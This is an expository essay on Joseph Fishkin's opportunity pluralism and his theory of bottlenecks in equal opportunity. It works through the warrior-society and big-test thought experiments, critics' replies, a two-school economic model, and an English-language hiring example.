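# Joseph Fishkin's opportunity pluralism and the bottleneck theory of gatekeeping

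## The warrior society and the trouble with making opportunities equal

Opportunity pluralism is a theory of equal opportunity by Joseph Fishkin, an American legal and political theorist. Fishkin looks at how a society arranges its opportunities, whereas most writers on the subject compare how much opportunity different people have. He asks how much depends on a single test, credential or decision-maker, and whether people who fail there have another route. He favours a society with many valued goals, many paths to them and many independent decision-makers.

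Fishkin developed the idea in *Opportunity Pluralism*, his 2009 Oxford doctoral thesis. The thesis became a book, *Bottlenecks* (2014), published while he was an assistant professor at the University of Texas; he now teaches law at UCLA. *The Anti-Bottleneck Principle in Employment Discrimination Law* (2014), a long law-review article, applies the argument to American employment law. In an interview for the University of Texas School of Law's *‘Bottlenecks’ Exposes Obstacles*, he said that the book draws on empirical studies but is not one itself. It offers a framework for thinking about opportunity, and the evidence for or against that framework has to come from particular cases.

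Fishkin uses the term "opportunity structure" for the paths, requirements and choices through which people reach jobs, roles and ways of life. He pictures it as a lattice of forking and intersecting paths that begins in early childhood, runs through schooling and work, and includes roles that are not jobs, such as parenthood. A bottleneck is a narrow place in this structure that people must pass through to reach many of the opportunities beyond it. In *Updated Links to Posts about Bottlenecks (here and elsewhere)* (2014), a blog post announcing the book, Fishkin gives as examples the SAT (an American college entrance test), a college degree, the ability to speak English, and membership of a favoured caste or racial group. Money can also be a bottleneck, as can an early skill such as reading. A gatekeeper is a person, institution or system that decides who gets an opportunity, such as an employer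 or an admissions office. A bottleneck forms when many gatekeepers set the same requirement, or when one gatekeeper controls access to many other paths. An odd requirement set by only one gatekeeper among hundreds does not create a bottleneck, because applicants can go elsewhere.

### What equal opportunity might mean

Philosophers use "equal opportunity" for several ideals, which they distinguish by asking which influences on a person's chances are unfair. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Equality of Opportunity* arranges them from thin to thick. Three matter for Fishkin's argument, and a place at a medical school can illustrate all three.

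Under "careers open to talents", anyone may apply and the school takes the best-qualified applicant. It may not turn people away for their race, sex or family connections. This ideal does not cover how applicants came to be well or badly qualified.

The American political philosopher John Rawls thought this was not enough. His principle of fair equality of opportunity adds that people with the same talent and the same willingness to use it should have the "same prospects of success regardless of their social class of origin". A bus driver's daughter must have had the same chance of becoming the best-qualified applicant as a doctor's daughter who is equally gifted and hard-working.

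Luck egalitarians go further and hold that nobody should be worse off than others except through their own responsible choices. They consider natural gifts as arbitrary as social class, because people choose neither. Luck egalitarians usually apply this principle to how well people's lives go overall, so they can let the gifted applicant have the place, provided the less gifted do not end up with worse lives because of it.

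### The warrior society

In 1962 the British philosopher Bernard Williams described an imaginary society in which warriors had great prestige and had always come from wealthy families. Reformers then opened the warrior class to anyone who could win a contest of physical strength, but nearly all the warriors still came from wealthy families because the poor were too undernourished to compete. Defenders of the contest could say that it excluded people for being weak, which is a sensible reason to reject a potential warrior, rather than for being poor.

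In *What is equal opportunity?*, Fishkin (2014) retells the story with two hereditary castes and a contest at the age of sixteen for a fixed number of warrior places. The warriors' children are better fed, healthier and more confident than the others, and they have in effect been training all their lives. They win, and everyone stays in the role that family background would have predicted. Williams called this kind of equal opportunity "quite empty", and Fishkin agrees.

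Better food would remove much of the unfairness in Williams's version, but much less in Fishkin's, where the advantage comes from sixteen years of upbringing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy follows a similar case through several rounds of reform. The state feeds every child properly, but wealthy children's schools teach agility and swordsmanship. The state then adds those lessons to every school, and now that many more children can seriously compete, wealthy parents hire private tutors.

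The principle of careers open to talents is satisfied once the contest is open to everyone. Rawls and the luck egalitarians would require further reform. Fishkin thinks they are right to want more, but that their own ideals cannot be fully achieved because of four problems, which he calls the problems of the family, merit, the starting gate and individuality.

### Family, merit, starting gate, individuality

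Parents give their children very different starts, and a state that respects family life can correct only part of the difference. Fishkin accepts that free warrior academies from the age of four would help a lot, but parents would still differ in how much they talk to their children, encourage them and practise with them. Rawls saw that a strict demand for equal chances raises the question "Is the family to be abolished then?", and hardly anyone answers yes. The philosophers Harry Brighouse and Adam Swift have tried to work out which parental advantages a society must tolerate. They argue that reading bedtime stories is part of the intimacy that makes family life valuable, while paying for an expensive private school is not. Their distinction would let a state remove a good deal of inequality, but bedtime stories alone would still leave children with unequal prospects. Fishkin said on The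 Inequality Podcast in 2025 that nobody should want to remove this remaining inequality even in an ideal world, because that would mean making all parents raise their children in much the same way.

Rawls's principle requires equal prospects only for people of equal talent and willingness. This does not avoid the difficulty, because somebody has to identify those people, and Fishkin argues that doing so raises the problem of merit. If the judges of the warrior contest go by the skill they see at sixteen, they reward the training that warrior parents provided. If they try to judge native talent instead, they may prefer a tall, well-coordinated boy who has never held a sword to a less gifted one who can already fight, even though the second boy is the better-qualified warrior. Judging by effort does not solve the problem, since confidence and the habit of practice also come partly from home.

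The problem of the starting gate concerns timing. If people are to compete on equal terms, there must be a moment when their chances are equal, after which the results stand. The political philosopher Clare Chambers had already attacked the idea of such a moment in *Each Outcome is Another Opportunity* (2006). She imagines two eighteen-year-olds, Jeremy and Jason, with the same talent, the same willingness to work, and similar families and schools. Both apply to Oxford, which has room for only one of them and takes Jeremy. Jason goes to a university that gives its students less teaching. They work equally hard and earn the same class of degree, but employers reasonably prefer Jeremy, because Oxford has developed his skills further. His first employer gives him important clients and expensive training. Five years later both apply for senior posts, and Jeremy is a far better candidate. By the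 third round of applications, Jason cannot compete with him.

Chambers draws a dilemma from the story. Egalitarians who equalise chances at eighteen and then stop are inconsistent, because later inequalities are of the same kind as those they corrected. If they continue, they must correct for past advantage at every hiring and promotion, which would require information about people's histories that nobody has and would often mean passing over the more skilled candidate. Fishkin makes the same point in *Bottlenecks*, an April 2014 post for the Brookings Institution, using the words of Chambers's title. Moving the warrior contest from sixteen to six would only reward what parents had done in the first six years, and would settle everyone's future ten years sooner.

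The remaining problem, individuality, arises because people need and want different things. Plato proposed in the *Republic* that the state should take children from their parents and raise them in common. Fishkin points out that even this would not settle what equality requires. In a state orphanage, one child might need glasses and another might need an aide to help her stay on task. These two would fall behind if the staff gave every child the same things, but staff who gave children different things would need a way to judge when those things were equal.

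People also form their wishes from what they see around them. Fishkin describes a girl in Florida who could have won an Olympic medal in the giant slalom had she grown up in Utah with parents who skied. Nobody she knows is interested in winter sports, and the ambition never occurs to her. Nobody has thwarted her, so nothing is wrong under a theory concerned only with thwarted ambitions. Every child in the warrior society is in a similar position for every pursuit except war. Equalising chances in the contest does not help with this and may make it worse. The philosopher Ann Cudd explains in her review of the book for Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews that when reformers equalise opportunities at a bottleneck, they encourage everyone to plan a life around it, and so narrow the range of lives that people consider.

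William Galston, a Brookings scholar, objected that some hierarchy is inevitable. Fishkin agreed in Brookings' *Reply to Galston*, and he accepts ranking in itself. He sees a problem when a high place in one hierarchy is the key to many other paths, as happens when money buys too much of what matters in other parts of life.

### How people come to have abilities and ambitions

The problems of merit and individuality both rest on an account of human development. Fishkin rejects the common view that a person's success has separate parts due to nature, upbringing and effort. Someone's genes and surroundings interact from the beginning, so asking how much each contributed to an ability is like asking how much of a rectangle's area comes from its length and how much from its width.

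Cudd illustrates the process with an example. Adults tell a child that she has a certain ability, so she works hard at it, gets ahead of other children and is given more chances to train. By sixteen she is very good, and each stage of her effort has been a response to some earlier success or encouragement. A talent also helps its owner only if other people notice it, and unconscious bias affects what they notice. Fishkin writes in the book that our ambitions and efforts "do not emerge fully formed from the ether". Few people would want to be professional athletes if there were no youth leagues and no professional sport.

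Fishkin concludes that no test can isolate merit from circumstance. This is a claim about what people deserve, and a test can still be an excellent predictor if it is true. The warrior contest may well pick out the sixteen-year-olds who will fight best. Fishkin said on The Inequality Podcast that he wants his own surgeon to be as skilled as possible, and that medical schools are right to look for people who will be. But the contest's judges cannot subtract from a candidate's score the part that she owes to her parents. In the law article, Fishkin writes that separating the chosen part of a performance from the unchosen part is impossible "in practice and even in ideal theory".

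If that is right, it is awkward for luck egalitarians, who must separate choices from circumstances before they can say which inequalities are fair. Albertsen (2015), in *Joseph Fishkin*, a review of the book, is not convinced that it defeats them. Even if Fishkin has shown that genuine effort does not exist, luck egalitarians could accept this and work out what follows, since all they ever wanted was that circumstances should not determine how people fare. This reply is consistent, but it has a consequence that Albertsen does not dwell on. If no choices remain to justify any difference, every inequality is unfair, and luck egalitarianism becomes a demand for equal outcomes, tempered by its supporters' other values. Chambers retells a parody by the philosopher Janet Radcliffe Richards that reaches the same conclusion. A headmaster who wants to offer equal opportunity corrects his admissions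 for sex, then cultural background, then upbringing, then genes, and finally finds that he must admit everybody, draw lots or close the school.

Albertsen's argument about glasses and aides is stronger. Most accounts of equal opportunity already cover how well a person can use what she has, and a theorist who asks for opportunities of equal worth to each person can provide for both children in Plato's orphanage without contradiction. Someone would still have to judge when a ski slope for one child is worth as much as a violin for another, but this difficulty of measurement gives little reason to abandon the ideal.

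### Levin's reply

Fishkin wrote in a post for Brookings that "Equal opportunity cannot actually be achieved." Yuval Levin, of the policy journal *National Affairs*, replied the next day in Brookings' *In Praise of Unachievable Goals*. Levin admired Fishkin's book but thought this statement mistook the nature of a political ideal, since people don't give up on improvement just because perfection is out of reach. Abraham Lincoln had described the equality in America's founding documents as a standard "never perfectly attained" but "constantly approximated", and Levin saw no reason to treat equal opportunity differently. He argued that Americans have in practice aimed at more equal opportunity, which is possible, and that Fishkin's own proposal is likewise a guide for gradual improvement rather than a final state. Levin saw opportunity pluralism as a means to greater opportunity for all, and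 therefore to more equal opportunity, so he thought Fishkin had no need to present it as a substitute for equal opportunity.

Fishkin largely granted the point about ideals. In Brookings' *From Bottlenecks to Opportunity Pluralism*, which appeared a day later, he agreed that loosening bottlenecks is "a direction of effort more than an end goal", and said that equal opportunity sometimes is too. He said a society that moves in this direction comes to look less like a pyramid, where people compete for ever fewer places towards the top, and more like a city, where a person has a choice of roads wherever she is. He went further on The Inequality Podcast in 2025, though without mentioning Levin, when he called exactly equal opportunities an "impossible dream" and added that he did not think it would be a good dream even if it came true.

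That addition matters because, as Levin rightly said, impossibility alone is a weak argument. Levin's claim that pluralism is merely a means to more equal opportunity is less convincing. If a society opens a new set of careers to everyone on the same terms, everyone has more opportunity, but the gap between the best and worst placed may not change.

The problem of the family mostly disappears if reformers aim to improve opportunities rather than make them equal. Free academies and school meals bring the opportunities of the warriors' children and other children closer together, and reformers can continue until the next step would intrude too far on family life. To judge when that happens, they need a view of how much family life is worth.

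Merit is a harder problem, because reformers need to know whether they are making progress. For Rawls's followers, progress means that equally talented and equally willing children come to have more nearly equal prospects. If Fishkin is right about development, nobody can tell which children are equally talented and willing. Reformers can use a cruder measure and count how many warriors come from non-warrior families. A rise from one in a hundred to one in five would be welcome on almost any view. But they could not tell how much of the remaining gap reflected merit, so they could never establish that the contest was fair.

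The starting-gate problem also partly remains. An employer can make partial allowance for past disadvantage, and Chambers's dilemma is less severe for someone who only wants to improve on what came before. But Levin doesn't explain how to divide the effort between infancy, age eighteen and mid-career. A fairer contest at sixteen also changes who loses without helping those who do.

Levin's reply does not address the core of the individuality problem, which does not depend on equality being unattainable. If the reformers succeeded completely and parentage no longer affected the result of the contest, there would still be as many warriors as before. Every child would still train for the same contest, and those who failed at sixteen would still have nothing else worth pursuing, unless the society also began to value and reward some other kind of life.

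## The big test and the case for many paths and many gatekeepers

Fishkin uses a second imaginary society to show what would be wrong with even a fair contest. Unlike the warrior society, which offers only one life worth having, the "big test" society has many good careers, but the only way into any of them is a single exam taken at eighteen. The score determines who may become a surgeon, a judge or an engineer, and nobody can retake the exam.

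### A perfectly fair examination

In his opening post for Brookings, Fishkin asks readers to suppose that the test is completely fair, that opportunities are perfectly equal, and that the four problems of equal opportunity have gone away. A follower of Rawls would then have no objection. Fishkin still asks whether "those who didn't make the cut" should have a way back.

The case is harder for Fishkin if everyone who failed was to blame. A boy with talent, good teachers and a quiet room to study in might spend the year before the test playing cards. If he failed, luck egalitarians would have no complaint on his behalf, since he brought the result on himself. Fishkin's objection would still apply, because it concerns how much depends on the result and for how long. In a passage of his book that Albertsen quotes, Fishkin worries about people who miss an important step at a particular age "for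 one reason or another", which covers laziness as well as bad luck. The card player may deserve to lose his place at eighteen, but it doesn't follow that at thirty, when he may be much more serious, he should still be shut out of every career the test controls.

Albertsen complains that Fishkin says little about people who squander their chances, and in particular about whether the resulting inequalities can be just. He also wishes Fishkin had joined the debate among egalitarians about "stakes", meaning how much should follow from winning or losing a position. The objection to the big test is in effect a view about stakes, since a score can fairly reflect a year's work without being a fair basis for deciding the course of a life. But this view doesn't settle how many further chances the card player should have, or who should pay for them.

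Fishkin also has a practical reason to distrust a final decision at eighteen. On The Inequality Podcast, he said that people at that age are often more wrong about the life they want than they would be a few years later, and mentioned students of his who came to law school after another career.

The big test makes equality easy to define. If it covers mathematics and not music, a mathematics tutor is worth more than a violin teacher, and a government can rank every child's upbringing on one scale. *Equality of Opportunity and Opportunity Pluralism* (Valvassori Bolgè, 2024) quotes Fishkin's argument from his book that a single test makes equal opportunity easier to conceive of but harder to bring about, because parents then have every reason to spend whatever they have on their children's scores. Richer parents have more to spend, so the more a society depends on the test, the less likely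 the test is to be perfectly fair.

### Whether any country is like this

William Galston agreed that such a society would be unwise as well as unfair, since people mature at different rates and some never show their promise in exams. In Brookings' *Bottlenecks, What Bottlenecks?* he named South Korea, China and France as countries that come close, at least for entry to their most prestigious universities. He did not think the United States belonged on the list. Americans can enter college at almost any age and transfer between colleges, and plumbers, welders and machine-tool operators often earn more than graduates in English or communications. Galston said he struggled to see what problem Fishkin wanted to solve.

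Fishkin conceded the point about tests in his reply for Brookings and said other countries should copy the American system's many routes into college. But he thought Galston had looked for only one kind of bottleneck. The big test is a qualification bottleneck, a score or credential that applicants must have. Reading is what he calls a developmental bottleneck, because people need it before they can learn much else. Money is an instrumental-good bottleneck, because people need it to get other things. In the United States, he argued, the worst bottlenecks are a middle-class upbringing and a middle-class neighbourhood. College is expensive and the welfare state is small, so a family's money affects nearly everything its children can do.

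This reply makes the theory more relevant to America but less distinctive, because Rawls and the luck egalitarians also object to the influence of family money. Fishkin needs to say what a society should aim for besides a weaker link between parents' income and children's prospects, and his four principles are meant to do that.

### The four principles

The first principle calls for a plurality of values and goals. People should disagree about what makes a life good, and want different jobs and roles as a result. They should also meet others with different aims, so that they can take up ambitions they would not have thought of. In *Algorithmic Pluralism* (2023), a paper that applies Fishkin's ideas to automated decisions, the warrior society improves when bookish children can become scribes or advisers and dexterous ones can become craftspeople. On Fishkin's view, creating these posts would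 not be enough, because if everyone still admired only warriors, the scribes would be people who had failed to become warriors.

The second principle is that as many valued goods as possible should be non-positional, and as many valued roles as possible non-competitive. The value of a positional good to its holder depends on how many others have it or on rank. A place at a city's most admired school is positional, because not everyone can attend the top school. The ability to play the piano for pleasure is non-positional, because a neighbour who learns to play doesn't reduce anyone else's enjoyment.

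Dascălu (2017), in *Joseph Fishkin, Bottlenecks. A New Theory of Equal Opportunity*, explains that parents will always want to help their children, but where fewer good things depend on rank, they have more reason to care how well a child is developing and less reason to care whether she is ahead of her classmates. Fishkin also wants to unbundle goods, as Albertsen puts it, so that a person who fails to get one can still get the others. For example, someone who never becomes rich could still live in a safe neighbourhood and send her children to a good school. Fishkin doesn't think competition can disappear, since there will always be more people who want to conduct an orchestra than there are orchestras.

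The third is the anti-bottleneck principle, which calls for many paths. Even people who want different things may all have to pass the same test to get them, as in the big test society. Fishkin proposes helping people get through a bottleneck, for instance by making a degree cheaper, and get around it, for instance by persuading employers to hire people without degrees.

Fishkin's main example is the German Gymnasium, the type of secondary school that is the main route to university. Schools choose its pupils by their primary-school marks and teachers' recommendations, so a child's academic future is largely settled very early. He contrasts it with American community colleges, which admit adults of any age without making them compete for places. Steven Durlauf, the economist who interviewed him for the podcast, recalled that his own mother started college in California at twenty-five, when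 applicants had to be either eighteen or high school graduates. But in the same interview Fishkin praised Germany's technical training, which leads to skilled work and earns more respect there than in the United States, where schools steer people towards a four-year degree.

Cudd points out that bottlenecks can also do some good. Entry standards give people a reason to study, and they fill classrooms with students who can keep up. A clear published criterion also protects applicants without connections from gatekeepers who would rather admit their friends' children.

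The last principle, a plurality of sources of authority, is that many different institutions, firms and individuals should have a say in what the opportunities are and who gets them. Fishkin would object to everything depending on one government, even if that government created varied careers, reduced the number of contests and opened several routes into every profession.

### Why there should be many gatekeepers

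Suppose a ministry of careers runs every entrance examination and runs them all well. Fishkin said on The Inequality Podcast that a government that sets up all the opportunities and competitions is a problem in itself, because it gives one decision-maker too much control over their shape. His objection applies even if the ministry is honest and competent, and there are several reasons to share it.

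Even a wise ministry makes mistakes, and the people it misjudges cannot apply to anyone else. If it wrongly rejects one good candidate in twenty, those candidates lose everything it controls. Suppose instead that five employers make the decisions, and each wrongly rejects one good candidate in five. If their mistakes are unrelated, the chance that all five reject the same good candidate is (1/5)^5, or about three in ten thousand. In practice the chance would be higher, because someone with a poor school record may look weak to all five. The employers also make more bad decisions than the ministry would, which hurts them and their customers, but one misjudgement rarely ruins an applicant.

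Another reason is that families prepare their children for whatever the ministry rewards. If it rewards quick reasoning, children will practise that, and developing patience or a good eye for colour will seem a waste of time. Better criteria would not prevent this, because any single set of criteria leaves something out.

A central authority can also select people only for roles that already exist. In a passage that Dascălu quotes from the book, Fishkin argues that individuals should be able to create "new paths and even new roles and goods that did not exist before". A woman who wants to start an unfamiliar kind of business needs one willing lender, and she is more likely to find one among fifty lenders with different views than if a single board makes every decision. Dascălu adds the old liberal worry that a monopoly over people's prospects invites abuse, and that even if the officials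 now in charge don't abuse it, later ones may.

Having many gatekeepers achieves none of this if they all apply the same rule. If the five employers in the example all bought the same test, a good candidate would again face a one in five chance of being rejected everywhere, which is worse than under the ministry. This can happen without anyone intending it. In his law article, Fishkin imagines a labour market in which one employer starts to check applicants' credit records, which hardly matters. Then the checks become cheaper, or the credit bureaus market them successfully, and most employers start using them. Each employer makes a small decision about its own vacancies, but together they create a serious bottleneck.

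Fishkin said on the podcast that he had not set out to praise American higher education, but while working on the book he came to appreciate how many separate institutions and decision-makers it has. He added that this makes pluralism possible only if the institutions don't all adopt "exactly the same goals and rules".

Cudd's remark about clear criteria points to a weakness in the argument, which is that gatekeepers who make their own rules can favour people they know. *Opportunity bottlenecks* (Cojocaru 2025) offers some evidence of how common this is. It uses a 2010 survey that asked people in 35 countries in Europe and Central Asia how important it was to have the support of someone influential when seeking a good job or a university place. About 56 per cent said it was very important or essential, and about 40 per cent had nobody to ask. People with higher social status were more likely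 to have someone. The survey recorded beliefs about how hiring works rather than observing it, but if those beliefs are roughly right, an anonymous national examination would be an improvement for many people without connections. A defender of pluralism can rightly reply that needing the right friends is itself a bottleneck, and an especially arbitrary one. But then the number of gatekeepers matters less than whether they reward different things and whether somebody stops them from rewarding friendship.

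### How the available roles shape what people want

Gatekeepers also influence what people try for. On the podcast Fishkin said that, after parents, a child's friends and their families matter most to her opportunities, because they show her what an adult can be. Where rich and poor families, or black and white families, live apart, children grow up with different ideas of the lives open to them. Durlauf retold a story he had heard from a professor at the University of North Dakota who has a medical degree and a doctorate from Harvard. The professor grew up on a reservation and went to Arizona State, where he did very well in biochemistry. When a teacher there suggested medical school, he answered that he "didn't know Indians can be doctors", and the teacher arranged for him to meet a Native American physician.

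No medical school had rejected this student, so a study of admissions would not have counted him as shut out. He needed to see that the role was possible for him. Fishkin thinks the first principle depends on the others because people will not want many different things unless they can see that many are open to people like them.

A bottleneck may also change the wishes of people who get through it. Cojocaru gives the case of someone who would like to enter one profession but has useful connections only in another, and who sensibly learns to want the job her connections can get her. His results give this idea limited support. People who thought connections important but had none were less satisfied with their jobs and their lives, and expected less social mobility. Among people who had connections, these differences disappeared. The survey therefore does not show that bottlenecks harm those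 who pass through them. But satisfaction is a poor measure of this harm, since someone who has adapted her wishes to the job she could get may well say she is satisfied with it.

### A thin idea of flourishing

If people's wishes depend on the opportunities around them, asking whether people get what they want is not enough to judge a society's opportunities. Children in the warrior society, for example, want to be warriors. Counting paths is not enough for a pluralist either, because nobody should welcome a new path into dangerous, badly paid work that people cannot escape.

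Fishkin therefore needs some view of what makes a life go well, and he wants that view to assume as little as possible. On the podcast he said that liberals are right not to build public policy around one picture of the good life, since deciding what counts as a good life is part of having one. But he still wants to distinguish opportunities that some people will find fulfilling from those that lead to great suffering or to "very limited lives". He takes his approach from the nineteenth-century English philosopher John Stuart Mill, whom he reads as a modest perfectionist. Perfectionists hold that some ways of living are better than others, whatever people prefer. Cudd reports that in the book Fishkin makes his idea of flourishing more definite with the capabilities approach, associated with the economist Amartya Sen, which judges a society by what its members are actually able to do and be.

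Cudd agrees with this but finds it too thin to guide anyone. A government cannot support every social arrangement, and she wants Fishkin to say more about which ones deserve encouragement. The opposite complaint is that even a thin idea of flourishing isn't neutral. A contemplative nun has given up money, family and most careers. An outsider might well call her life very limited, but she may think it the fullest life there is. An official who decides whether to count the convent as a valuable path is making a judgement about what is worth doing.

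Answering either complaint makes the other harder to answer, because a fuller account of flourishing would help the official decide but would give more people reason to reject it. Fishkin returned to the subject in *Bottlenecks and Flourishing* (2016), a response to critics of his book, and in 2025 he still called it "a tricky problem" on which people would disagree. The problem is manageable in most of the cases where he wants to apply the theory. For example, nobody needs a theory of the good life to see that people with bad credit are better off if more employers will consider them. The problem becomes serious when a government has to choose which new paths to fund.

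### The economists' objections

Economists are particularly likely to reject an official idea of flourishing. Maniquet (2017) reviewed Fishkin's book for the *Journal of Economic Literature* in *Opportunities, Welfare, and Social Justice* and found that the theory conflicts deeply with economic theories of equal opportunity on responsibility and respect for preferences.

Economists use "respect for preferences" to mean that each person is the authority on what is good for her. They infer from her well-informed choices how much she values one set of options over another, which lets them compare sets that have little in common. Fishkin denies that upbringings can be compared on a common scale, because different opportunities are valuable for different reasons and because an upbringing changes what the child will later care about. Economists also usually divide the causes of inequality into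 those for which society should compensate people, such as a lack of inborn talent, and those for which people are responsible, such as effort. Fishkin thinks no such division is possible. Maniquet also believes that the book's way of looking at opportunities could help economists fill gaps in how they define well-being and social justice.

Valvassori Bolgè tests a narrower claim, which he attributes to Fishkin, that a society must choose between equalising opportunities and making them more plural. He tries to show with a simple model that it can do both. His paper grew out of a master's dissertation that Maniquet supervised.

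Valvassori Bolgè's model has two occupations, such as mathematician and musician. Every child has some talent for both, and a government that cares most about the worst-off person decides how much to spend on teaching each child one of the two subjects. The children find out only later which occupation they prefer. He allows for Fishkin's account of development by letting their schooling influence that preference.

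An example with two children illustrates the result. Anna could earn 1 as a mathematician and nothing as a musician, and Ben the reverse. The government has 1 unit to spend on teaching, and each unit raises a child's earnings in the subject taught by 1. Let *t* measure how much a child turns out to prefer mathematics, with every value between 0 and 1 equally likely. The child values being a mathematician at *t* times what the job pays and being a musician at (1 − *t*) times what that job pays, and takes whichever job is worth more.

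If there is only a mathematics school, the government equalises earnings in mathematics by spending the whole unit on Ben. He can then earn 1 in either occupation, and his prospects, averaged over all the tastes he might develop, are worth 0.75. Anna gets no funding, and her prospects are worth 0.5. If there is a school for each subject, each child gets half a unit and can earn 1.5 in the field that suits them. Both children's prospects are then worth 0.75, so Anna is better off for the same total spending. Valvassori Bolgè proves that an egalitarian government will always prefer two schools to one, provided that at least one child is better at each occupation. The result also holds when the government equalises expected well-being instead of earnings.

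This is a good answer to anyone who thinks egalitarians must favour a single contest, but it is less clear that Fishkin thinks so. He holds that equality is easier to define in the big test society but harder to achieve there, and the second belief agrees with the model. Valvassori Bolgè also acknowledges that, unlike Fishkin, he assumes a common scale, without which the figures of 0.5 and 0.75 would be meaningless.

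The two-school society is also not very plural. A single authority assigns each child to a school based on talent, much as German schools select pupils for the Gymnasium. Anna ends up with one well-paid career and no alternative. If she discovers a strong love of music, so that *t* is only 0.2, her best option is still to be a reluctant mathematician, worth 0.3 to her. Ben, with the same taste and the education he received when there was only a mathematics school, could be a musician, worth 0.8. The average doesn't show this difference, because one excellent option counts the same as two decent ones. Valvassori Bolgè has shown that equality can require variety across a population. Fishkin also wants each person to have a choice, and to keep it as she gets older.

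### When a reform helps the advantaged more

Equality and pluralism can still conflict over a particular reform. In a hypothetical town, the children of graduates can realistically enter ten occupations and other children can enter four. The council could leave things alone or choose one of three policies. It could attract new industries, which would create occupations for everyone but more for graduates' children. It could persuade existing employers to drop requirements that keep other children out. Or it could close the six occupations that only graduates' children can enter.

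| Policy | Occupations open to graduates' children | Occupations open to other children | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 10 | 4 | 6 |
| New industries | 16 | 6 | 10 |
| Fewer requirements | 10 | 7 | 3 |
| Closing occupations | 4 | 4 | 0 |

Someone who cared only about the gap would close the six occupations, and would rather do nothing than attract the new industries. Hardly anyone holds this view on its own, since closing the occupations helps nobody. Rawls allows unequal opportunities if they improve the opportunities of those who have less. A follower of his could accept the new industries if there were no better policy, but would choose to drop requirements because that does more for the other children. Valvassori Bolgè's government would rank the policies the same way, since it looks first at the worst-off group, which has seven options if requirements are dropped and six if the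 new industries come. Luck egalitarians would regard any remaining gap as unfair and want to compensate the other children for it.

A pluralist would refuse to close the occupations and would prefer either of the other reforms to no change. She would not object to the wider gap in itself. To choose between the two reforms, she would need to know what the new jobs require, which the table doesn't show. If most of them require the same university degree as the old ones, the degree matters more than before, and families have more reason to organise childhood around it. If the new employers look for different things, the town has become more plural.

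She also has an indirect reason to care about the gap. Fishkin said on the podcast that inequality produces inequality of opportunity, because parents use their money to buy opportunities for their children. If the graduates' children grow richer and outbid other families for housing and schools, the six occupations open to the other children may shrink to five in the next generation. He also said he finds giving priority to people who have the least more persuasive than objecting to inequality as such. A pluralist who accepts both points will usually agree with Rawls's follower about what to do. They will differ mainly over gains to the better-off that harm nobody, now or later.

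The table is easier for an egalitarian to use, because she can read the gap directly from it. A pluralist would have to weigh the number of occupations against how different they are, how many ways lead into each, and how many independent gatekeepers control them, and Fishkin gives no formula for this. The economist Paolo Brunori wrote in a 2016 review, which Cojocaru quotes, that the most intriguing question for economists is whether anyone can "formalize and measure the degree of pluralism of a society". Cojocaru describes his own survey as only a partial answer. It measures only one bottleneck, the need for connections, so the council could not use it to work out which of the two reforms would make the town more plural.

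## An English-language requirement and how to judge a bottleneck

Fishkin offers a method for judging a single requirement, though he has no formula for measuring the pluralism of a whole town. His simplest example is the need to speak English in the United States. In the law article, Fishkin observes that English helps in almost every job and is essential in many. People also need it to prepare for jobs, for example by earning qualifications, and for much of life outside work. On The Inequality Podcast in 2025, he still used a society's dominant language as an example of a "major bottleneck". Nobody could abolish this bottleneck, and Fishkin doesn't propose to, but schools, employers and governments can make it tighter or looser. His method helps to decide where they should try.

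### Three kinds of bottleneck

Fishkin's three kinds of bottleneck are qualification bottlenecks such as a diploma, developmental ones such as reading, and instrumental-good ones such as money. In *The Disability–Employability Divide*, a review of Fishkin's book, the law professors Areheart and Stein (2015) note that he uses "qualification" to mean what a path really requires, whatever the official rules are. Being a man can therefore be a qualification for a job even if the advertisement doesn't mention sex.

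A family that speaks little English may meet all three kinds of bottleneck. The mother can't work at a hospital that demands a certificate in English. Her seven-year-old can't follow the teacher, and so falls behind in arithmetic as well. The father has found a good evening course but can't afford it. Telling these problems apart is useful because they have different solutions. The hospital could change its rule, the school could teach in two languages for a while, and the city could pay for the course.

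### Strictness, pervasiveness and the number of people affected

Fishkin judges the severity of a bottleneck by its strictness and its pervasiveness. Strictness is how far a requirement decides the outcome. An employer may refuse everyone who doesn't speak English, or may merely count English in an applicant's favour. Pervasiveness is the share of valued paths on which people meet the requirement, and Fishkin uses the share of all jobs as a rough measure. Areheart and Stein give the example of attractiveness, which many employers prefer but don't require, as a bottleneck that is pervasive but not strict. An employer's refusal to hire people with children is strict but not pervasive, because few employers do this.

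Suppose a town has 100 vacancies, and Marta, who has just arrived and speaks little English, applies for all of them. If no employer cared about English, she would have a 10 per cent chance at each job and could expect about ten offers. Now suppose that some employers require English and others mildly prefer it. Her chance falls to zero with the first group and to 8 per cent with the second.

| English requirement | Jobs closed to Marta | Offers she can expect |
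|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 10 |
| A bar at 5 jobs | 5 | 9.5 |
| A mild preference at 60 jobs | 0 | 8.8 |
| A bar at 60 jobs | 60 | 4 |

The bar at five jobs is stricter than the preference at sixty, but Marta loses fewer offers to it. Only the bar at sixty changes her prospects drastically. Fishkin doesn't say how to combine strictness and pervasiveness into one number, and expected offers are just one way to do so. If Marta is a nurse and the five barred jobs are the only nursing posts in town, she would much rather face the mild preference.

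A preference can also be stricter in practice than it looks. If every vacancy attracts a fluent applicant who is otherwise as good as Marta, an employer who uses English only to break ties will never hire her. Counting job advertisements can also understate the barrier, because it leaves out the steps before applying. If 15 of the 40 jobs with no English rule require a certificate from a college that teaches only in English, then 75 jobs are closed to her, not 60.

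Fishkin treats the number of people a bottleneck affects separately from its severity. The English requirement at sixty jobs is equally severe whether the town has one newcomer like Marta or three thousand, but it is a bigger social problem with three thousand. He also counts people who get through as affected if the effort reshapes their lives. An engineer who spends three years of evenings learning English, and so gives up the courses she would have preferred, is affected even though she ends up with a job.

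### Legitimacy and the chart

A severe requirement may still be sensible, so Fishkin next considers its legitimacy, or how well it serves a justified purpose. In hiring, he takes this to mean, as a first approximation, whether the requirement predicts who will do the job better. In Marta's town, 35 of the 60 employers that require English might be hiring people such as ambulance dispatchers, who couldn't do their jobs without it. The other 25 might be hiring night cleaners and warehouse packers, for whom English makes little difference.

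Fishkin draws a chart with severe bottlenecks at the top and mild ones at the bottom, legitimate ones on the left and arbitrary ones on the right. His general aim is to move bottlenecks down and to the left. If ten of the 25 employers without a good reason for the English requirement dropped it, it would apply to 50 jobs and be justified at 70 per cent of them, up from 58 per cent. If all 25 dropped it, 35 jobs would still require English, all with good reason.

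| | Legitimate | Arbitrary |
|---|---|---|
| **Severe** | English, where many jobs truly need it. Help people learn it, and drop it from jobs that don't need it. | A test that most employers use but that predicts little. This is the strongest case for change, by law if a law would work. |
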